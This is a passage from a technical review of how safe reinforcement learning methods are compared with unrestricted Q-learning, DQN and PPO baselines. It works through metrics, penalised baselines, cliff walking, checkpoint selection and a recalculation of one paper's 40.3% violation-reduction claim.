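None of these rankings shows whether the winner is good in absolute terms. On a stock-management problem, all eight algorithms had zero cost, and the best, OnCRPO, earned a reward of 7,599. Ramanujam and colleagues also tried a classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level. It earned 10,949, close to the optimum of 11,266 that an optimisation program calculated.

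### Successes per violation

A ratio seems to avoid the need for weights. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a task policy to pursue the task and a recovery policy to steer the robot back to safety. A safety critic estimates the probability of a future violation. If the estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy then learns from the outcome as if its own action had produced it, so it can learn which proposed actions don't advance the task.

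According to its project page, *Recovery RL* compares methods by the ratio of total task successes to total violations, because every method trades safety against progress on the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method made this trade 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in six simulated domains, and three times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid an obstacle.

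These differences are large, but we can't tell from the ratio alone how they arose. An agent with 100 successes and 1 violation has ten times the ratio of an agent with 400 successes and 40 violations, yet it completed only a quarter as many tasks. The ratio also stays the same when both numbers grow by the same factor, so 10 successes with 1 violation score the same as 1,000 successes with 100 violations, even though 100 violations may be unaffordable if each one breaks a robot.

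Episodes that end in neither success nor violation don't affect the ratio. Suppose a cautious agent succeeds in 2% of episodes, breaks a rule in 0.1% and runs out of time in the rest. Its ratio is 20. An agent that succeeds in 90% and breaks a rule in 10% has a ratio of 9. The cautious agent ranks higher although it almost never completes the task.

Recovery RL's safety critic learns from recorded examples before the agent starts on the task. These examples may come from controlled demonstrations or from the robot's previous work, so the count may leave out earlier violations, as it may with Doan and colleagues' restrained DQN.

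The ratio of successes to violations is unstable when violations are near zero. With 100 successes, going from two violations to one doubles the score from 50 to 100, and with no violations the score is undefined. Adding 1 to every violation count avoids the division by zero, but an agent with no violations would then score 100 after 100 successes and 1,000 after 1,000, so its score would depend on the length of the experiment. Averaging the ratios across runs can also mislead, because a single run with few violations can dominate the average. If three runs each have 100 successes, with 1, 10 and 10 violations, the average of their ratios is 40, while the ratio of the totals is about 14.

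Dividing return by cost rate in the Safety Gym results gives 1.25 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 1.21 for CPO, 1.09 for TRPO, 1.00 for PPO and 0.98 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian ranks last, below unrestricted PPO, because it reduced PPO's return by 76% and its cost rate by only 75.5%. It would rank first under a weighted sum that put enough weight on cost.

Dividing by the excess over budget instead moves PPO-Lagrangian up to second place with a score of 9.2, behind TRPO-Lagrangian with 18.4. These scores are unreliable because the denominators are so small. If TRPO-Lagrangian's excess had been 0.001 instead of 0.018, its score would have been 331, though either excess would count as approximately zero under the constraint-first rule.

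### Return against violations so far

All these rules reduce a training run to a few numbers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) instead plots the policy's return against the total number of violations so far. The curve shows how good the policy was after the first 50 violations, or the first 500. This is useful when each violation does harm and training time is plentiful.

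The ranking can depend on how many violations are acceptable. Suppose method A reaches a return of 2,000 after 50 violations and 3,000 after 200, while method B reaches 500 after 50 and 4,000 after 200. A is better if only 50 violations are acceptable, and B is better if 200 are. The curves of return against violations cross, so neither method is better at every limit. The same curves also show how many violations each method needed to reach a given return.

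Thomas and colleagues' method, SMBPO, learns a model of the robot's movements and practises in it, looking a few steps ahead. In the model, an unsafe state is a trap in which the agent receives a penalty $C$ on every later step. They prove that, with accurate predictions, the best policy avoids unsafe states if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $H$ is the largest number of steps between the point of no return and the accident. For a car, that point comes when it is too fast to brake in time. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, a penalty just above 0.106 per step is enough. With $H = 100$ it has to exceed 1.73, because the agent discounts an accident that is further away.

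"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" compared its method, SMBPO, with several others, including Recovery RL, on four simulated robots with five seeds each. A violation, such as falling over, ended the episode. The usual bonus for staying upright was removed so that the return would not reward safety a second time. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than the safe methods that don't learn a model, with a fraction of the violations. An unrestricted version of the same algorithm learned about as fast but had more violations.

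The plot does not show how much time or computation each method needed. A single run of SMBPO took up to 72 hours on a GPU. A very safe method also has a short curve. If it finishes training with only 100 violations, the plot has no point for it at 500 violations to compare with another method's policy.

Each method's curve also depends on how cautious its settings are. When Thomas and colleagues raised $C$, SMBPO had substantially fewer violations but gained reward more slowly. If two methods are compared at one setting each, any difference between them may therefore come only from the settings. Thomas and colleagues tuned the rival methods using the procedure from the Recovery RL paper. They chose two shared safety settings to suit Recovery RL and kept them for the other rival methods, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

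### Counting safe successes

Another way to combine the two measures is to count only the episodes that succeed on both. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, define the *safe goal count* as the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and keeps every cost within its budget:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\text{goal reached in episode } i \text{ and } C_j(\tau_i)\le b_j \text{ for every } j\right)$$

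$C_j(\tau_i)$ is the $j$-th cost in episode $i$, $b_j$ is its budget, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A "safe" episode can still contain violations. In their experiments, the budget is 5 and each step in a forbidden area costs 1, so an episode with five such steps is safe.

In the test, an agent has to navigate one, two or three rooms containing forbidden areas. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The new method, SafeDSR, separately learns which states the agent will visit and how unsafe those states are, so it can adapt quickly when the forbidden areas move. SafeDQN is a DQN with a Lagrangian penalty. The table averages the middle half of the seeds, which reduces the effect of unusual runs.

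| | Goals, one room | Safe goals, one room | Goals, two rooms | Safe goals, two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25,754 | 1,012 | 10,034 | 3.5 |
| TRPO-PID | 7,514 | 6,899 | 15 | 0 |
| SafeDQN | 15,966 | 8,164 | 1,213 | 98 |
| SafeDSR | 6,714 | 3,792 | 3,491 | 2,138 |

In two rooms, PPO-Lagrangian reached the goal nearly three times as often as SafeDSR but hardly ever safely. TRPO-PID, which adjusts its penalty more quickly, had an average final cost of zero but hardly ever reached the goal. The safe goal count sensibly ranks both far below SafeDSR, since it gives no credit for an idle agent or for one that breaks the limit in every episode. Some of SafeDSR's lead may come from tuning, since Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method and used default settings for most of the others, as they acknowledge.

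However, the count doesn't penalise unsafe episodes. They add nothing, just like a harmless episode that runs out of time. In one room, SafeDQN has the highest safe goal count in the table, ahead of TRPO-PID. But on a plain average over all ten seeds, it also reached the goal over budget about 7,800 times, compared with about 830 for TRPO-PID. If each of those episodes had injured somebody, SafeDQN would be a poor choice.

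The nine-square grid has the same problem. In 1,000 moves, the robot on the long route reaches the goal about 167 times and never falls. On the short route it reaches the goal about 231 times and falls about 26 times. The short route has the higher safe goal count because its episodes are shorter and falls don't lower the count.

This also means the measure penalizes unsafe episodes at the start of training only lightly. The safety penalty in SafeDQN and SafeDSR stayed at zero for the first 100,000 steps, a fifth of the run, because the delay helped SafeDSR explore. That period lowers the safe goal count only by the safe successes the agent might otherwise have had. Reporting the number of unsafe episodes next to the count would show how the delay affected safety.

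## What does an unrestricted Q-learning or DQN baseline show, and what does it hide?

An unrestricted baseline shows whether a task is dangerous enough to test a safe method and roughly how much reward an agent can earn by ignoring safety. In CRAX, unrestricted PPO met the cost budget on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway at the easiest level, on Walker Pathway alone at the middle level, and on no task at the hardest. Therefore, only the tasks where PPO exceeded the budget can test a safety mechanism.

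The baseline's reward helps readers recognise when a safe method has learned nothing. At the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk without letting four of its feet touch the floor. Tomilin and colleagues report that five of the seven safe methods finished far below the cost budget of 25 but earned a reward of 0.1 or less. Unrestricted PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 136, so the robot can learn to walk in the time allowed. But this doesn't show that a safe robot could have earned more than zero, because walking on two of its six legs may be too hard.

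The baseline's violation rate also depends on how the designer sets up the task. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tests its method, PS2-RL, on a simulated vehicle that must follow a path swinging 2.5 metres to either side of a centre line while staying within 1.8 metres of that line. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly would be out of bounds 49% of the time, and every episode would count as unsafe. If the path swung only 1.7 metres, the same vehicle would never go out of bounds. The task is a fair test of whether a method can give up accuracy for safety, but the designer partly determines how large the gap is between safe and unrestricted agents.

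For this task, the best accuracy a safe vehicle could achieve is a better yardstick than the unrestricted agent's accuracy. Such a vehicle would follow the path where it lies inside the lane and keep to the edge of the lane elsewhere. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared distance from the path) would be about 0.36 metres, compared with 0.53 metres for PS2-RL.

### Telling the baseline what is unsafe

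An unrestricted learner often has no reason to avoid violations, as with the robot that keeps to the short route on the nine-square grid. If a new method never falls, this may be because of its safety mechanism, or because it is the only agent in the experiment that is penalized for falling.

A penalised baseline, which is the same learner with a fixed amount subtracted from its reward at each violation, can separate these explanations. Researchers need to try several penalty sizes. On the grid, a penalty changes the robot's route only above 11 points, so researchers who tried only 10 might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

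In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did this with a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. At each of 250 steps it earned up to 1 point for being close to the path, so the highest possible return was 250. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path, so a perfect flight would break them.

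The method adds a shield, called a safety filter in the paper, that uses a model of the drone to look 20 steps ahead and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The training program also subtracts $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and it starts every episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe path. The baseline is PPO without these changes, with a penalty of $\beta$ points for each step that breaks a limit.

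Each version was trained with five seeds. The returns in the table come from tests after training and exclude the penalties. When the filter was on, it corrected every agent's actions, including the baselines'.

| | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| PPO, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
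| PPO, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filtered, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best filtered agent earned 6.9% more than PPO without a penalty, but only 1.8% more than PPO with a penalty of 0.1. (The paper's text gives 7.3% and 2.0%, slightly more than its table supports.) A well-chosen penalty therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the gain. The remaining gain of 3.8 points is small compared with the spread of about 14 points in each return.

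The difference in violations is much larger, and the penalties don't explain it. The best penalised baseline still broke a limit on 67% of training steps, compared with 0.22% for the filtered agent. A penalty of 1 did worse than 0.1 on both return and violations, and PPO didn't converge with higher penalties. But the filtered agents had other advantages, including a very accurate model of the drone and safe starting states. The baselines could start an episode in a state where no action could keep the drone within its limits.

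With the filter off, every agent broke the limits in testing. Agents trained with a small correction penalty could also barely fly, and the best one's return dropped from 214.1 to 31.2. With $\alpha = 10$, the average return didn't change, but its spread widened from 14 to 50 points. The low violation rate in training was therefore due to the filter and doesn't show that the agents had learned to be safe. Relying on the filter is harmless if it stays on after training, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues intend.

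They also trained agents in a more detailed simulator and tested each one in five flights on a real Crazyflie. The best filtered return was 20% higher than unpenalised PPO's, and filtering cut training violations by a factor of more than 17. Compared with PPO at a penalty of 1, the best filtered return was only 1.4% higher, and filtering cut training violations by a factor of about 5.

These gains in return and safety come from different settings of $\alpha$. The agent with the fewest violations (2.7% of training steps, at $\alpha = 10$) had a return of 305.5, below the penalised baseline's 311.7. The agent with the highest return (316.1, at $\alpha = 1$) broke a limit on 6.3% of training steps, less than half the penalised baseline's 14.3%. However, the spread around that 6.3% is ±7.5 points, which is larger than the 6.3% itself.

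### Low and high penalties

Yun and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an unrestricted method that learns from stored experience, with a low and a high penalty. Besides the lane task, they tested a drone that had to fly a vertical loop peaking at 3.5 metres while staying under a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested each trained agent in 1,000 episodes. MPS and CBF-RL, like PS2-RL, are designed to guarantee safety.

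| | Lane: error | Lane: safe episodes | Drone: error | Drone: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

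On the lane task, 1.8% of episodes are safe with the low-penalty baseline and 100% with PS2-RL, but the high-penalty baseline also reaches 100%. On the drone task, the share of safe episodes differs by 0.1 percentage points between PS2-RL and the high-penalty baseline, and the worst violation was 4 millimetres. PS2-RL's advantage over the high-penalty baseline is therefore mainly accuracy. Its error is about half as large on both tasks, which is still a substantial improvement. A penalty between the two sizes might have narrowed this gap, but two settings are too few to tell.

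The high-penalty baseline also followed the loop more closely than MPS or CBF-RL. Neither of those methods ever broke the safety limit on the drone, while the baseline broke it in about one episode in a thousand. Whether that difference matters depends on what happens when the drone touches the ceiling.

PPOCost, CRAX's penalised baseline with a fixed weight of 1, finished within the budget on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPOLag, whose penalty adjusts itself, finished within the budget on seven, eight and eight tasks respectively, so it had an advantage only at the middle and hardest levels.

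On some tasks, the fixed penalty (PPOCost) beat more elaborate methods. At the easiest level of Point Circle, PPOCost earned a reward of 103.8 at a cost of 11.9, while PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS all earned less at a higher cost. At the hardest level of Walker Pathway, PPOCost earned 4,303, about twice as much as the next-best method that stayed within the cost budget.

On Point Push, by contrast, PPOCost's cost was six times the budget at the easiest level, so a weight of 1 was too low there. On Humanoid Velocity, its cost was only 1.0 at that level, which suggests a lower weight might have earned more reward without breaking the budget. Tomilin and colleagues report testing different safety settings for five of the other methods, but not different weights for PPOCost. PPOCost's results are therefore a lower bound on how well a well-tuned fixed penalty could perform.

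### Falls caused by random actions

An epsilon-greedy agent keeps having accidents after it has learned how to avoid them. Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking problem is simple enough that we can calculate how many. A code listing in *Numerical Computing with Python* gives the usual settings, which are a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. In UBC's *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), an ordinary move has a reward of −1, while a fall has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

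The shortest path takes 13 moves: one up, eleven right and one down. On eleven of them, one of the four possible actions leads over the edge. These are the move from the start, where "right" is fatal, and the moves from the ten squares above the cliff, where "down" is. At each, the agent picks the fatal action with probability $0.1 \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.025$. Ignoring detours, the probability of at least one fall in an episode is

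$$1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 0.24$$

An agent that knows the shortest path perfectly still falls in about 24% of episodes. Its average reward is about −47 per episode, including the repeated attempts after each fall. With random actions switched off, an agent using the same table of values never falls and earns −13. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent would fall in about 2.7% of episodes.

Sarsa, by contrast, learns to keep away from the edge, because its update includes the agent's actual next action, $a'$:

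$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right)$$

Some of these next actions are random steps over the cliff, and they lower the value of the squares along the edge. *Temporal Difference Learning* on rlbook.pages.dev explains that this steers Sarsa away from the edge. The detour is worthwhile because each move along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of losing 100 points, an expected loss of about 25 points over the ten squares. Walking one row higher adds only two moves and loses 2 points.

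Zhong implemented Q-learning and SARSA in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and found the same difference in their paths as Sutton and Barto did. According to rlbook.pages.dev, both learn the same best policy if $\epsilon$ is zero.

Sarsa has no safety mechanism or list of forbidden states. It falls off the cliff less often than Q-learning only because its estimates account for its own random actions. A safe method that beats Q-learning there may therefore have no advantage over Sarsa, which is just as simple to run.

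An agent's violations while it is exploring also need to be counted separately from those of its *greedy policy*, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If researchers test a safe method without random actions but count Q-learning's falls during training, $\epsilon$ alone can produce a difference of 24 percentage points on the cliff. If they test only the two greedy policies, they miss every fall during learning. Reporting training violations and greedy-policy violations for both agents avoids these problems.

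### Unequal knowledge and tuning

A safe method often has information that the baseline can only get by having accidents. The drone filter had a model of the drone, and PS2-RL uses the exact equations of motion. Zhang and Guo's method learns from demonstrations, while Ji and Filieri's agent trains in simulation. Prior knowledge is a legitimate way to prevent accidents, but a comparison with a baseline that lacks it can't separate the value of the knowledge from the value of the method.

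Researchers can give the baseline the same information as the safe method. If the safe method has a simulator, a penalised DQN can train in it before entering the actual environment. If the safe method has demonstrations, the DQN can start with them in its memory.

Yun and colleagues include a comparison of this kind for their method, PS2-RL. It first trains a recovery policy that brings the robot back to a small region of guaranteed safety. It then trains the main policy, with a safety layer that changes any action that would make recovery impossible. To measure what learning the recovery policy adds, they replaced that policy with a hand-designed one and changed nothing else. Both versions were safe in every episode, but the drone's position error was 1.34 metres with the hand-designed policy and 0.59 metres with the learned one.

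They also removed the safety layer after training, and no drone episode was safe. When they instead trained without the layer and added it only for testing, every episode was safe, but the errors were 41–45% larger. The safety therefore comes from the knowledge of the drone's dynamics built into the layer, while training with the layer mainly improves accuracy.

The 100% safety record also excludes prior training, as did the count for Doan and colleagues' restrained DQN. In PS2-RL's first phase, an episode ends when the agent either reaches the safe region or breaks a limit, so the agent can learn from its failures. This phase lasts 3 million simulated steps for the vehicle and 5 million for the drone. For the drone, the second phase also starts from a policy already trained to fly the loop without safety restrictions.

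Tuning can change a ranking even when it has nothing to do with safety. Tomilin and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the algorithm rewards an agent for varying its actions. They ran three seeds at each value. These are the rewards on the easiest level of Point Push:

| Entropy coefficient | PPOLag | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 53.5 |
| 0.005 | 25.3 | 50.3 |
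| 0.02 | 70.1 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS earned twice as much reward as PPOLag at the benchmark's usual setting of 0.005, but less than half as much at 0.02. Costs stayed between 24.2 and 26.4 throughout, so researchers could not have detected the difference in tuning from violations. In a fair comparison, researchers give each method the same number of tuning runs and report the settings they tried as well as the one they chose.

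### Choosing which DQN to report

DQN's performance can drop suddenly in the middle of training, so the result depends on which *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the agent, researchers test. One reason is that DQN's training target uses the highest of several uncertain value estimates. If four actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1 on average. The agent may choose a dangerous action because its estimated value is too high, and training can spread that error to other states.

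Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) had to deal with this in *How to Learn from Risk* when they tested SafeDQN, a version of DQN for self-driving cars. (Girstl and colleagues also call one of their methods SafeDQN.) SafeDQN trains one network to estimate reward and another to estimate the risk of a crash, then combines the two estimates with a weight that rises while the car crashes too often. The car had to complete six simulated driving scenarios, and each method trained for 2 million steps in four separate runs.

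They reported the highest return among the safer checkpoints. For each run, they first removed every checkpoint whose crash rate was above the run's tenth percentile, which leaves roughly the safest tenth. They then took the highest return among those left, along with its crash rate. These are the averages over the runs:

| | DQN return | DQN crashes | SafeDQN return | SafeDQN crashes | PPO return | PPO crashes |
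|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78 | 0% | 150 | 0% | 141 | 8% |
| Right turn | 74 | 30% | 156 | 0% | 111 | 10% |
| Roundabout | 42 | 4% | 44 | 0% | 118 | 18% |
| Highway driving | 14 | 20% | 107 | 18% | 144 | 20% |
| Highway merge | 4 | 0% | 5 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| Highway split | 40 | 0% | 132 | 0% | 148 | 6% |

This rule is reasonable for choosing which car to use, since nobody has to deploy the last checkpoint. It is less suitable for measuring safety, because the lowest of many measured crash rates is partly due to luck. Suppose a car crashes in 2% of episodes throughout training, and researchers test 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes each. Each test has a 13% chance of showing no crashes. If the tests are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one shows none, so the car would probably appear in the table with a crash rate of 0%.

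It is unclear how many checkpoints each maximum was chosen from, because Schmidt and colleagues state that they evaluated the policies every 50 million steps, which can't be right for runs of 2 million steps. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would remove the effect of lucky selection. Reporting the last checkpoint as well would show how stable the method is. Schmidt and colleagues do plot the accumulated crashes in evaluation over all of training, which shows reliability better than the best checkpoint does.

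Several choices in this experiment helped the baselines. DQN and PPO lost 100 points for each crash, so their reward also discouraged unsafe driving. Schmidt and colleagues also tuned the shared settings for DQN and reused them for SafeDQN. But they set a crash limit of 0.001 per episode for SafeDQN and 0.01 for RCPO+, a constrained version of PPO. This allowed RCPO+ ten times as many crashes, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

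SafeDQN had a higher return than DQN in all six scenarios and never a higher crash rate, so a comparison with DQN alone shows no trade-off between return and safety. The comparison with PPO does show one, because PPO had a higher return than SafeDQN in four scenarios but more crashes in all six.

### From tables to networks

A safe method that beats tabular Q-learning may not beat DQN, because the two learn about danger differently. On the cliff, eleven state-action pairs lead over the edge. Each fall changes only one entry in the table, so the tabular agent has to fall eleven times to learn about all of them. It may do so even without random exploration. Every move has a negative reward, so if every entry starts at zero, untried actions look better than tried ones, and the agent tries each fatal step.

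In a neural network, one fall can lower the estimates for "down" along the whole edge. That could prevent the other falls, but it could also make the agent avoid harmless squares that look similar. The network can also forget earlier falls, because DQN learns from a memory of recent steps, and older falls drop out of that memory as the agent improves. In CRAX's tests of SAC, which uses the same kind of memory, the memory held only the latest million steps of a 500-million-step run, so after the first few million steps the agent was no longer training on its earliest accidents.

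A method that keeps a list of dangerous states could prevent many falls compared with tabular Q-learning. Compared with a DQN, it could prevent fewer if the network generalises well, or more if the network forgets. A tabular experiment can't distinguish these cases, but it is useful for checking that a method works as intended, because the correct answer is known.

### A small set of controls

On the nine-square grid, the effect of each control can be calculated exactly. The table describes agents that have finished learning. The rewards do not include the penalty of 12 points per fall.

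| Agent | What the control isolates | Falls per episode | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, ε = 0.1 | – | 15% | 4.3 |
| Unrestricted, ε = 0 | Random actions | 10% | 5.1 |
| Penalised, ε = 0.1 | A reason to avoid falls | 4% | 3.3 |
| Penalised, ε = 0.1, with "right" blocked at the start | Prior knowledge | 1% | 3.4 |
| Best constrained policy, budget 0.05 | The benefit over existing safe methods | 5% | 4.55 |
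| Robot that pushes against the wall | Safety without doing the task | 0% | −30 |

Suppose a new method falls in 1% of episodes and earns a reward of 3.4. That is over 90% fewer falls than in the first row, but a penalised Q-learner with information about one dangerous action does equally well. Turning off the penalised learner's random actions removes its remaining falls and raises its reward to 4, without any new method.

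The controls differ in how much work they take. Testing the greedy policy or a robot that stays still requires no further training. Lowering $\epsilon$ during training requires new runs, because it can also slow learning. Penalised baselines require a set of runs for each penalty. An equally informed baseline takes the most work, because someone must decide how an ordinary learner should use the same knowledge.

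An established constrained method is a useful control only if it works on the task. In Yun and colleagues' lane test, the worst run of CPO left the lane by 77 metres, so beating it there is weak evidence for a new method. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried CPO and another safe method on their drone, but neither converged. Researchers can check whether such a baseline meets its safety limit, which should match the new method's, and whether it earns more reward than an agent that does nothing.

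Trivial policies can also show that a task tests very little. In Schmidt and colleagues' highway-driving scenario, a car that chose its actions at random performed competitively. It tended to drive more slowly than the traffic, and the other cars adjusted to its lane changes. The trained agents still crashed in 16–38% of episodes. Researchers would need to compare a low crash rate in this scenario with the random car's before crediting it to learning.

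## How do published comparisons with Q-learning and DQN hold up on a close reading?

Ji and Filieri compared their method with tabular Q-learning and DQN on four tasks, and they claim in their abstract that it had 40.3% fewer safety violations at comparable reward. The reduction appears to be real, but the average fall in the violation rate is about 28.7%, not 40.3%, when recalculated from the paper's own results table.

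### Practising on counterexamples

The agent starts without a map and learns online, in the actual environment, by ordinary Q-learning or DQN, while the program records every episode. After each episode, the program updates its estimate of how often the agent fails. The safety requirement limits this rate, for example to 20% of episodes. Once the program has at least 50 samples, it interrupts online learning for practice if the odds that the agent is over the limit exceed a preset value. That value was 1 in the main experiments, so practice began once a breach looked more likely than not.

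The program then builds a small model from the recorded episodes. It draws boxes labelled unsafe that contain every unsafe state the agent has found. These boxes may also contain a few safe states (5% on most tasks, 15% on one). The program merges neighbouring boxes that have the same label and behave alike, and estimates the probabilities of moving between boxes from the recorded frequencies. On one task this reduced 3,200 states to 30.

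An optimisation program extracts a *counterexample* from the model, a smallest set of states and actions that would break the requirement. On the nine-square grid, with a limit of one fall in twenty episodes, the counterexample contains only the start square, the action "right" and the pit. The program then excludes that answer and searches again. Two equally small counterexamples lead through the centre. In one, the robot steps down into the pit, and in the other, it moves right and slips. With tabular Q-learning, the search favours actions with high Q-values, so it would tend to find the slip, which the robot is more likely to encounter.

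The agent practises offline inside each counterexample. The program replays recorded moves that fit the counterexample and penalises the agent when a run reaches an unsafe state, which lowers the Q-values of the actions that led there. Practice runs are designed to end in an accident, so the agent learns nothing new about reaching the goal. It then goes back online with the lowered values, which make those actions less attractive but don't forbid them.

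Ji and Filieri argue that learning converges to a policy that earns the highest possible reward and meets the safety requirement, if one exists. No such policy exists on the nine-square grid, because the short route earns the most reward and the robot falls in 10% of episodes when it takes that route. They expect the Q-values to oscillate in such cases, and the agent may still settle on the unsafe policy in the long run. The method is therefore meant for tasks where the highest-reward policy is also safe enough. A finding of "comparable reward" is less surprising on those tasks than on tasks where safety requires giving up reward.

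### Four tasks and their baselines

In all four tasks the agent moves up, down, left or right and must reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. DiscreteGrid has two goals to visit in order, and each move has a 15% chance of going in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout, but positions are continuous and the length of each move varies. FrozenLake8x8 is a slippery grid with holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only one time in three. In MarsRover the agent explores part of a real Martian canyon system, where boxes can't exactly match the outlines of the unsafe regions.

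The baseline is tabular Q-learning on DiscreteGrid and FrozenLake8x8, and DQN on the two continuous tasks. Ji and Filieri also ran QL-LCRL on the first two. QL-LCRL is a form of Q-learning that adjusts the reward during learning to encourage behaviour that satisfies a logical formula, which describes what the agent should achieve and avoid. They left QL-LCRL out of the continuous tasks because the version available for those learns entirely from randomly sampled data, so it doesn't explore in the relevant sense. They plotted averages over ten runs of each method.

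### Redoing the 40.3%

The first two columns below are the published safety rates. The other two are new calculations from them.

| | Q-learning or DQN | Counterexample guidance | Rise in safety rate | Fall in violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.299 | 0.572 | 91.3% | 38.9% |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| HybridGrid | 0.548 | 0.687 | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| MarsRover | 0.681 | 0.775 | 13.8% | 29.5% |

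On DiscreteGrid, the safety rate rose by 0.273. Divided by the old safety rate of 0.299, that is a rise of 91.3%. Divided by the old violation rate of 0.701, it is a fall of 38.9%. The averages over the four tasks are

$$\frac{91.3+30.7+25.4+13.8}{4} = 40.3, \qquad \frac{38.9+15.7+30.8+29.5}{4} = 28.7$$

The 40.3% is the average rise in the safety rate. Ji and Filieri describe it correctly in their introduction, but in their abstract they call it a reduction in violations. The abstract of the conference version, *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has the same wording. If the baseline had 100 accidents, a reader of the abstract would expect about 60 with the new method, but the table implies about 71.

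The comparison with QL-LCRL follows the same pattern. QL-LCRL's safety rates were 0.387 on DiscreteGrid and 0.401 on FrozenLake8x8, and counterexample guidance raised them by 47.8% and 10.5%. The average increase is 29.1%, the figure in the abstract. The violation rates fell by 30.2% and 7.0%, an average of 18.6%.

Relative rises in a safety rate are a poor way to summarise results like these, because they are largest where the baseline was worst. DiscreteGrid alone accounts for more than half of the 40.3% average rise. Without it, the average rise drops to 23.3%, while the average fall in violations changes only from 28.7% to 25.3%.

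### Is the reward comparable?

The results table gives a second number beside each safety rate. It is evidently the method's reward, since this fits Ji and Filieri's remark that the DQN ended with a higher reward on MarsRover.

| | Q-learning or DQN | QL-LCRL | Counterexample guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.924 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 0.753 | – | 0.78 |
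| MarsRover | 0.947 | – | 0.86 |

Reward rose by 4–7% on three tasks and fell by 9% on MarsRover. "Comparable" is a fair description of the four tasks together, but it is less accurate for MarsRover, where Ji and Filieri call the DQN's advantage marginal. If the goal is worth 1 and nothing else earns reward, a reward of 0.947 means the agent missed the goal in 5.3% of episodes, while 0.86 means it missed in 14%, more than two and a half times as often.

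Ji and Filieri suggest that safer exploration is slower to find the best policy because it is less speculative. The boxes may also contribute to the delay. MarsRover is the task where up to 15% of the safe states may count as unsafe, and practice then discourages the agent from crossing them. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that this can happen when the best route runs through a narrow safe gap between two unsafe areas.

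### What the averages hide

The safety requirements allowed violations in 35% of episodes on FrozenLake8x8 and 20% on the other tasks. The target safety rate is therefore 0.65 for FrozenLake8x8 and 0.80 for DiscreteGrid, HybridGrid and MarsRover. In the table, counterexample guidance is below target on all four. The largest gap is on DiscreteGrid, where its safety rate is 0.572 against a target of 0.80.

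Yet Ji and Filieri report that on DiscreteGrid the method passed its target much sooner than the others and needed no more offline practice after the first 1,000 episodes. The table and the learning curves can both be accurate, because an average over training includes the early period before the agent had learned anything.

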